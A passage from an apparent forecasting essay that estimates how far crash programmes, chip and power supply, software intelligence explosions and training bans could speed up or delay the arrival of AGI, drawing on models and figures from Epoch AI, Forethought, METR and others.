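New factories can't help much within two years, so a crash programme would have to rely on reassigning chips, converting factories and finishing data centres sooner. Faster data centre construction can save many months. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years.

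A new factory could be running within five years, but the extra chips might not save much time. Suppose the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and a programme doubles the output of new chips from year three onwards. The world would then reach its year-five computing power only about seven months early. Doubling output saves less than a year because computing power would more than double each year anyway.

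Over fifteen years, companies can build several generations of factories, and probably more of the factories that supply their equipment. Suppose computing power would otherwise grow by 30% a year, roughly what improvements in chips alone would deliver in the long run if spending stayed flat. If a programme raised this growth to 60% from the fifth year onwards, computing power would reach the level otherwise expected in year fifteen about 4.4 years early. Annual spending on AI infrastructure would have to slightly more than triple by then.

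| Wait without the programme | What the programme changes | Time saved by extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Almost no new factory output | Close to zero |
| 5 years, with computing power growing 2.5-fold a year | Output of new chips doubles from year 3 | About 7 months |
| 15 years, with computing power growing 30% a year | Growth rises to 60% a year from year 5 | About 4.4 years |

These examples show how long it takes to reach a given amount of computing power. AGI would arrive sooner by the full time saved only if computing power were the bottleneck. Even so, the examples suggest that the cap on speedups is tight for someone who expects AGI in two years and quite loose for someone who expects it in fifteen. The time saved by pooling also depends on how fast computing power is growing. A fivefold increase equals little more than a year of growth at fourfold a year, but about six years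 of growth at 30% a year.

Private investors' caution adds to the wait. Epoch AI argues that they would rather increase computing power tenfold at a time and see whether the product makes money before deciding on the next step. It guesses that each tenfold increase lengthens lead times by about a year, though it thinks a much smaller delay is plausible. On its 2025 figures, this would push a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030 to around 2035. A government could skip some of this delay by paying for the next factory before anyone knows whether the last one was worthwhile.

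That slowdown had not clearly appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, compared with the 2.2-fold growth it had assumed for OpenAI in 2025. The two companies may have postponed the slowdown by taking a larger share of existing supply.

AI could also reduce the waits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two ways AI could help produce more computing power, one of which is designing better chips. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many chips as the world already has would take about 12 months. At the growth rate in late 2026, new chips would match the existing total in computing power after about nine months.

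Second, AI and robots could build and run more chip factories. This takes years, and Davidson and colleagues expect robots to be capable of it only after AI has automated software research and chip design. They think it about 80% likely that robot-built factories could sustain accelerating growth by themselves, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. Such factories could hardly affect a two-year forecast, though they might matter a great deal over fifteen years.

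### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much AI progress depends on continued growth in computing power in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The 50% reliability horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew exponentially.

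In their model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute or better algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute. The model allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Since both past trends were steady, the model implies that:

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

Here c is a constant the authors estimate from past data. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

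Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. The delay is longer for 80% reliability, at seven years, because AI reaches that level later and more of the necessary progress has to happen after growth has slowed.

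The model was tested on different sizes of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and the compute varies. The results fitted the predicted pattern fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, but the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top. If they do level off, the delay to one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Including the number of human researchers makes little difference, because halving the growth of compute would still cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

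The model assumes that AI can't speed up its own software research enough to make up for scarce compute. If it can, these delays may be far too long. The dates may also be too late because AI systems improved at long coding tasks faster in early 2026 than the AI Futures Project had expected. The slowdown wouldn't delay a milestone that AI reaches before 2028.

The slowdown comes from ordinary limits on investment and supply, so it belongs in the baseline forecast rather than among the derailments. But it could make a boost more valuable. If public money kept computing power on its old trend after 2028, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability four years sooner in the model. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer take over other users' chips, fourfold annual growth would require investment to more than double every year. From Epoch's figure of perhaps $1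 trillion in 2027, investment would have to rise to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of current American GDP. The United States devoted a larger share of its economy to the Second World War, but factories would also have to supply all that hardware on time. A government could therefore win back some of the four years, but probably not all.

### An American "Manhattan Project" for AI

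In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* criticises the commission for giving hardly any detail about the programme or reasons for it. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated the physical scale such a project could reach in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an article for Epoch AI. They imagined the government pooling private AI chips and spending about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak.

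Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. Apollo's peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho calculated that three years of Apollo-scale spending could buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). They reached a similar figure by pooling all the chips they expected the United States to have by the end of 2027. Their headline estimate is a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, about two years ahead of schedule and about 500 times the size of the largest run when they made the estimate.

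The two-year figure may be slightly too high. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year from early 2025, they would be 500 times larger in about four and a half years, or mid-2029, which would make the project about a year and a half early. With fivefold growth, it would be only about a year early. Berg and Ho also estimate that pooling chips alone would gain about a year, which suggests that much of the speedup comes from reassigning chips.

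Berg and Ho's estimate of how much power the project would need looks too low. They say it would need the equivalent of 27 million H100s and 7.4 GW of electricity, which it could get from gas-fired power stations already planned for 2027. But at the end of 2025 OpenAI needed 1.9 GW for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At that rate, 27 million would need about 30 GW. Even if chips became 40% more efficient in each of the next two years, the project would need about 15 GW. Berg and Ho assume that the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed. They may have reduced the power in proportion, which could explain the low figure, but a chip running at that speed can still use most of its full power. The project could spread the training over several sites, but this would make it harder to coordinate the chips.

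Berg and Ho's budget would also make less difference now. Private investment in AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of American GDP, so Apollo's share of GDP would equal only about a quarter of that investment. Public money could matter more if private money ran out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

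A government can do things that companies can't, however, such as waive permits. Epoch AI notes that federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, while building a chip factory in the United States took about two and a half. Skipping the review could save years on a project that hasn't started, but it wouldn't speed up one that already has its permits and is waiting for machines.

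The government can also decide who gets scarce parts. The Defense Production Act lets it put its own orders ahead of others, and officials used the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. American restrictions on exports to China had a similar effect on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), leaving more for American AI without adding factories. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI, new American rules then closed off that market, and American chip designers soon took nearly all of the supply.

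### What earlier crash programmes sped up

The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, and the first atomic bomb exploded in a test in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion and had the highest wartime priority for materials. Nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work best, so the project saved time by building plants for several methods at once instead of trying them in turn. But the plants could still produce uranium and plutonium only gradually, and in August 1945 the United States had enough for only a few bombs.

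Operation Warp Speed, which the American government launched in May 2020 to get COVID-19 vaccines sooner, also paid for work that might have been wasted. The government spent more than $10 billion, partly so that companies could make doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December. Even with this funding, the trials had to wait for enough participants to catch the disease, and the programme depended on years of earlier vaccine research.

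Both programmes saved time by working in parallel and accepting waste. An AI programme could do the same by ordering power stations and memory plants it might not need, or by developing several chip designs at once, but it would still have to wait for the factories. Berg and Ho add that developers usually take time to test their methods at intermediate sizes before attempting a much larger training run. This may be one reason that training GPT-4.5 took longer than OpenAI expected. A government can pay for more tests, but it still has to learn from the earlier ones before running the last.

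These examples may make crash programmes look better than they are, because people remember the ones that worked. Engineers in both cases also had a clear target, whereas a programme for AGI might spend years building the wrong kind of computer, or complete a training run that doesn't produce AGI.

### The time it takes to set up a state project

Pooling chips takes time too. The government would have to decide who was in charge, compensate companies, move researchers or connect their offices securely, and vet people before they could see secret work. Some researchers would fail the checks or refuse to join. Google's and Amazon's chips need different software from Nvidia's, so engineers would have to rewrite programs before one project could use them all. Secrecy also makes it harder for people to learn from each other's mistakes. During the Manhattan Project, some staff at the Oak Ridge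 uranium plant didn't know how much enriched uranium they could safely store together until scientists from Los Alamos came to explain.

These delays could cancel the benefit of pooling. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, about half of the long-run gain from extra computing power comes directly from larger training runs, and the rest comes later, as experiments produce better algorithms. If pooled chips are worth a year of growth, they might bring progress forward by six months at first. A reorganization that stopped research for six months would cancel that initial gain.

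Taking chips away from customers would also reduce the revenue AI companies use to buy their next chips, so the government would have to replace that revenue or accept slower growth later. Companies that expected the state to take their chips might stop buying more before the project began.

A government could avoid much of this by leaving the companies in place and giving them money, permits and priority for parts. This would start faster than a full takeover but pool fewer chips. Berg and Ho leave open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on private companies. With a baseline of two years, a full takeover would probably save a few months at most and could easily cause a delay. With a baseline of five years or more, six months of reorganization matters much less.

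### How to tell whether the cap is hard or soft

The most useful evidence is how much production increases when customers offer more money. If prices rise but factories produce only what they had already planned, more spending can't raise the cap while that lasts. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion of investment in its 2026 financial year went on higher component prices, so about 13% of the budget bought nothing extra.

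Memory is a good test of whether money can shorten lead times, because some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. If the extra money brings substantially more HBM to market before the plants due in 2028, lead times are more flexible than SK Group's chairman suggested. Judging this requires looking at memory output as well as the shortage, because a fall in AI spending could end the shortage without any new factories. For lithography, the equivalent test is whether ASML can make many more than 85 EUV machines in 2027.

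If power is the hard limit on a speedup, finished chips will pile up in warehouses while data centres wait for electricity, and the price of new chips will fall even while rents for running chips stay high. If companies keep opening gigawatt data centres within a year or two of starting construction, power limits a speedup less than we would expect from its usual lead times.

Once OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals use most of the world's AI chips, the growth of new computing capacity will be a broader test. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chip production is more flexible than the 2025 estimates assumed. If growth falls towards 30% a year while demand and prices stay high, factories are the limit, and a government would have to build new ones and wait several years for the chips.

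## Whether software progress can outrun the limits of chips and experiments

Better software lets a company get more out of the chips it already owns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly this happens, and its own calculations assume that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If the world's computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year, the combined effect is the same as 7.5-fold yearly growth in computing power with no change in software.

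If AI researchers doubled the pace of software progress, so that algorithms became nine times as efficient each year instead of three, AI would reach the level otherwise expected in five years about 21 months sooner. Doubling the output of new chips from the third year onwards, with software improving at its usual pace, would save less than four months. The software speedup needs no new factories, so lead times for chips and power wouldn't prevent it unless software research itself depends on a growing supply of chips.

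### Why research needs experiments

Researchers usually have to test whether a change to an AI system helps by training one model with the change and one without, then comparing the two. Most ideas fail, and some that work in a small model fail in a large one.

Suppose a company has a thousand ideas, and testing each one would occupy all its chips for a day. The tests would take a thousand days, whether the company ran them one after another or all at once on a thousandth of the chips each. Adding a million AI researchers wouldn't shorten that unless they could find smaller tests or tell in advance which ideas to drop. If they could test each idea at a hundredth of the size, all thousand tests would take ten days.

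Some experiments also have to run one after another. If the result of each test determines what to try next, ten one-week tests take ten weeks, even if there are spare chips. The longest step is training a new model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put some current training runs at three months or more. If a company needed each generation of AI to design the next, and each took three months to train, it would get at most four generations a year.

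### Unlimited researchers and a fixed number of chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing power becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimising company will use about 20% more of it per researcher when the elasticity is 2, and about 5% more when it is 0.5.

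Tom Davidson applies this idea to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without more chips. Let K be computing power, L the amount of research labour (human or AI) and Y the pace of software progress, with all three equal to 1 today. Then:

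Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so an elasticity below one means ρ is negative. In that case L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with computing power fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). The table shows how many times faster software would improve with more research labour and the same chips.

| Elasticity | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
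|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

A difference in elasticity that barely changes the result with ten times the labour changes it enormously with a million times as much. The result also depends on giving labour and computing power equal weights of 0.5. If computing power had a weight of two thirds, unlimited labour at an elasticity of 0.71 would raise the pace only 2.8-fold.

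Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would not last long. According to Davidson, estimates for the wider economy imply that progress could reach at most 2 to 100 times its current pace. A company could not sustain even that pace, because new ideas become harder to find and progress would slow again once labour stopped compensating for this.

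### Two answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to compare each company's computing power per employee with the price of computing relative to wages.

Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace computing power. The estimate was high because computing had become much cheaper relative to wages and the companies had bought far more of it per employee.

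Their second model counts experiments close in size to the largest models instead of raw computing power. Each of these experiments became more expensive over the decade, because the largest models grew faster than computing prices fell. The estimated elasticity in this model was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

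If the elasticity is above one, software progress can accelerate without limit as long as AI labour grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. If it is below one, unlimited acceleration requires each improvement to make the next so much easier to find that even a fixed team of humans would eventually set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true one had stayed constant. But if it changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments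 never changes in the data. The 2024 figure is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments.

The elasticity may also change as AI labour becomes abundant. In an online exchange about the estimates, Whitfill accepted that it might fall below one partway through an explosion, which would then fizzle out. A measurement from 2024, when companies had perhaps a few thousand researchers each, is weak evidence about a company with millions of AI researchers.

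### Davidson's case for a late limit

Davidson argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide for similar reasons. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion might multiply AI labour by thousands or millions. They also count additional workers, but not workers who are cleverer or think faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be nearer to one, perhaps because firms need years to reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, which fast-thinking AI researchers might do in days or weeks.

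All this is reason to distrust the 0.7, but it doesn't supply a better number. Davidson bases his own estimate mainly on what he thinks unlimited researchers could do. They could find bugs before running an experiment, stop failing experiments early, choose better ideas and learn more from small tests. He finds it implausible that this would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than thirtyfold, which puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. His judgement is informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum speedup.

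Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments, supposedly a fixed input, grows. The sceptic answers that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so such experiments became scarcer, yet algorithms kept improving.

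That reply is not decisive, because the number of researchers and the total supply of computing power both rose steeply in the same decade, and either could have made up for the lost experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Many past improvements may therefore have helped only because computers kept growing. If so, a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually have better algorithms than it could use. But the same pattern could have arisen because researchers expected larger computers and looked for algorithms to suit them, in which case they would look for different ones if they expected computers to stay the same size.

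Davidson's last argument is that only one route to faster software progress has to work. If large experiments become the bottleneck, AI researchers can turn to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), better prompts, or software that helps a model use tools, all of which need less computing power. How far these methods can go without new underlying models is an open question.

Davidson concludes that computing power probably wouldn't hold back a software explosion until its later stages. But in the table, with a thousand times today's labour, an elasticity of 0.83 already allows only a third of the speed that an elasticity of 1 does. Davidson himself gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

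### Whether progress speeds up or fades

Even if computing power were no obstacle, a speedup could fade as ideas became harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how many more papers the next doubling needs.

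| Doubling | AI researchers | If each doubling needs 3 times as many papers | If each needs 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

Ideas become harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress fades. In the second, the workforce grows faster, and the doublings come so quickly that all of them together never take more than eight months. In reality, some limit on software efficiency would end the process first.

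Eth and Davidson summarise this with r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Eth and Davidson take estimates of r from fields where Epoch AI compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Across fields, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for one kind of logic solver. Researchers in these fields had more computing power every year, which made possible some of the progress that the estimates count as the result of research effort. After allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether software progress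 would accelerate at all.

Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a median of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from the 1.4 for image recognition and doubled it to 2.8 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, then cut it to 3 and again to 1.7 because chips would stop growing in number and scale. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for the easiest ideas being gone by 2030. Their full range is 0.4 to 3.6.

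Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are less optimistic. They calculate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research output, so allowing for its scarcity cuts the returns to labour about threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden's two cuts for hardware are similar, at a combined factor of about 2.4. Most of the gap comes from their upward adjustments, without which the same cuts would take the 1.4 down to about 0.6. The two pairs therefore disagree mainly about how much more research a more capable AI can do than extra copies of the old one, which neither pair has measured directly.

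### Three years of progress in one

To find out how fast an explosion might go, Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. They assumed that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They drew four quantities from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
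|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They estimate about a 60% chance that the explosion packs more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it packs in more than ten. The chances of the same amounts of progress in four months are about 40% and 10%. They assume that growing computing power contributed half of past AI progress and software the other half, so three years of AI progress means six years of software progress.

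These forecasts cover what follows full automation, not when it arrives. They also assume that the company never pauses for safety checks or legal advice, or to let people catch up. But the simulations may understate progress in one respect, because they hold computing power constant after automation, when in practice it would probably keep growing.

The most important assumption is an elasticity of exactly 1. Three years of progress in one requires software to improve at an average of six times its recent pace. In Davidson's formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.71 caps the pace at 5.7 times, so the 60% would fall to zero. At an elasticity of 0.83, 900 times the labour gives about ten times the pace, enough for three years of progress in one. Ten years in one would require 20 times the pace, which would take about 100,000 times today's labour. The 60% is not even a rough guide for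 someone who doubts that researchers can replace computing power.

The immediate speedup has slightly better support. In a survey that used the same definition of automation, five AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden call their whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

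### The wait for each new model

Training time would slow an explosion even if chips were plentiful, but better algorithms can shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson give the example of a company that makes training 30 times more efficient. It could use a factor of three to finish sooner, cutting a two-month run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If the first run takes three months and each later run takes a quarter less time than the one before, any number of runs fits into a year.

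In a variant of Davidson and Houlden's model, training must take half as long each time the pace of software progress doubles. On their rough median, software then has to double six times, rather than five, before its pace doubles. In a paired comparison, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, from 56% to 57%. When progress slows, training runs can lengthen again, which offsets some of the loss from shortening them.

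In that variant, however, training runs can keep getting shorter without limit. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its own model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Very fast takeoffs became less likely, so the project's earlier forecasts had given them too much probability.

Training time matters much more to a forecast of weeks than to one of years. Even if training a generation of models always took three months, a company could train twelve in three years. It could also improve a model between runs with fine-tuning and better tools. So the wait for new models is good evidence against superintelligence arriving within a few weeks of automation, but it hardly affects whether AGI comes in 2032 or 2035.

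### How much AI was speeding up research by late 2026

Anthropic has published more figures than most companies on AI's part in its research and development. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and that the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Neither figure measures how much faster the work gets done. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would finish only about a third faster. AI may also do work that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

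Surveys come closer to measuring speed. Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. An earlier METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and few people today could say from memory how long a task would have taken without AI.

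Higher productivity for each person also needn't speed up the whole company's progress by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies a speedup from AI of roughly 1.8 times. One would expect about that speedup if labour had become four times as productive while computing power had not. In the formula with equal weights, four times the labour gives 1.6 times the pace at an elasticity of 0.5 and twice the pace at an elasticity of 1. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes both, so the estimate doesn't help to choose between these elasticities. Their predictions would differ enough to tell apart only with much more AI labour.

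Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI was already improving AI strongly enough for progress to accelerate by itself, without growth in human labour or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is more than 1:

returns to research × extra research effort per gain in AI capability × gain in capability per gain in algorithmic efficiency

They put the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The second must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, so each additional index point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research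 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they took Anthropic's fourfold figure and assumed that AI had provided no speedup in February 2025. The index had risen by 16 points since then, so the estimated gain was about 9% per point, compounded. By this estimate, AI was speeding up research but not setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

The gap between 9% and 15% is narrower than it looks. The 9% is an average, and if AI had provided all its help over the last eight points, the gain would have been about 17% for each of them. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, which would reverse the conclusion. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about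 4% a point, well below either threshold. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the returns to it are lower and the threshold is higher.

Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, also conclude that the gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. The second condition is demanding, since they describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and say direct evidence on slow training runs is lacking.

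The speed of progress alone is a poor sign of whether AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly each improvement helps produce the next with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In that model, a company's progress can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying, for instance because the company is buying more chips.

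A real acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt in which AI improves some parts of the training process but not others. If one program runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, after which the parts AI hasn't improved limit further progress. AI may be better at improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making a model cheaper to run, than at finding new designs that only a long experiment can test.

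The newest model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), makes a related distinction between AI that does its existing research tasks more efficiently and AI that can take over tasks only people could do before. Efficiency gains help less and less while people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. By design, the model excludes shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can't show whether they would prevent an intelligence explosion.

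### Feedback that the forecast already includes

Forecasters who move AGI earlier on learning that AI does a quarter of Anthropic's research would often be counting the same speedup twice. The AI Futures Project's model already includes AI speeding up AI research. So, less explicitly, does any forecast that extends the rapid trends of 2025 and 2026, because AI helped to produce them. Feedback of the expected strength therefore belongs in the baseline, unlike a crash programme, which would be a boost on top of it.

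The forecaster may still overestimate or underestimate the strength of the feedback. Suppose 12 years of work remain at the old pace, and the baseline assumes that AI will make research three times as fast on average, so that AGI arrives in four years. If AI makes research four times as fast, AGI arrives a year earlier than the baseline. If AI only doubles the pace, because experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, AGI arrives two years later. Uncertainty about software feedback should therefore widen the baseline in both directions, and it doesn't justify listing only delays.

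A forecaster who extends a trend from before AI could write useful code, and holds the trend's pace constant, should move the date earlier to account for the missing feedback. The AI Futures Project's coding milestone already requires so much automation that its arrival date depends on how much AI helps along the way.

### The last stage and the wait before it

When the feedback starts matters as much as how strong it becomes. Suppose a forecaster expects AI research to be fully automated in six years and AGI two years later. If automation makes the last stage ten times as fast, AGI arrives 1.8 years earlier. Making it a hundred times as fast saves only about two more months, because a speedup in the last stage can't save more than the two years that stage was expected to take. A 50% increase in pace during the first six years would save two years on its own.

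Even dramatic claims about what happens after automation can therefore have little effect on an AGI forecast. Lifland's January 2026 medians put expert-level AI two and a half years after the Automated Coder, so an instant leap from one to the other would have made his date for expert-level AI earlier by only about that much, and left his date for the Automated Coder unchanged. The effect could be much larger for superintelligence, or anything else that comes well after automation.

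There is less evidence on partial automation. Davidson and Houlden ran a variant in which AI's contribution rises gradually over five years, from a 10% speedup to the full speedup. The chance of ten years of progress in one is 32% in this variant, up from under 20%, but they attribute the increase to the higher returns and more distant limits they chose for an earlier starting point. They also assumed the five-year period, so the variant can't show how much sooner early help from AI would bring full automation.

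If computing power becomes the bottleneck, the supply of chips will matter more in the last stage than it does now. In Davidson's formula with an elasticity of 0.71, doubling computing power today would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast. With nearly unlimited AI labour, the same doubling would make it twice as fast, because the AI researchers would have been waiting for experiments. A crash programme that delivered chips at that stage would therefore speed up progress more than it would today, and a war that destroyed half the chips would slow it more.

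## How long bans, wars and economic collapse would delay AGI

A disruption and the delay it causes are rarely the same length. A two-year government ban on large training runs might delay AGI by a few months, two years or three years. The delay is shorter if chips, money or ideas accumulate during the disruption and speed up progress afterwards. It is longer if the disruption destroys factories or scatters the people who know how to run them.

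Suppose the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, for a combined 7.5-fold. Suppose also that AGI is four years away at that pace, and that all frontier training then stops for two years.

| During and after the two-year halt | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|
| Chip production and research freeze too, then resume where they left off | 2 years |
| Chips accumulate, but research stops | 1.1 years |
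| Chips accumulate, and software research goes on at half its usual pace | 6–7 months |
| Everything freezes, and no new chips arrive for another three years | 3.4 years |

In the second row, the world has 6.25 times as much computing power when the halt ends, equivalent to about 11 months of ordinary progress. In the last row, AI progresses on software alone for three years, at a little over half its usual speed. That delay would be longer if software research needs a growing supply of chips. The second and third rows probably understate the delay, because companies that suddenly had six times the computing power would still need time to test their methods at that scale.

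The delay from lost expertise is harder to quantify. American companies started building almost no nuclear reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s. When they built two at the Vogtle power station in Georgia, they finished about seven years late and spent more than twice the original budget, partly because few builders and suppliers had done the work before. AI researchers returning after a long ban would have an easier time than those builders if their code and models had survived.

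### The company pauses of 2026

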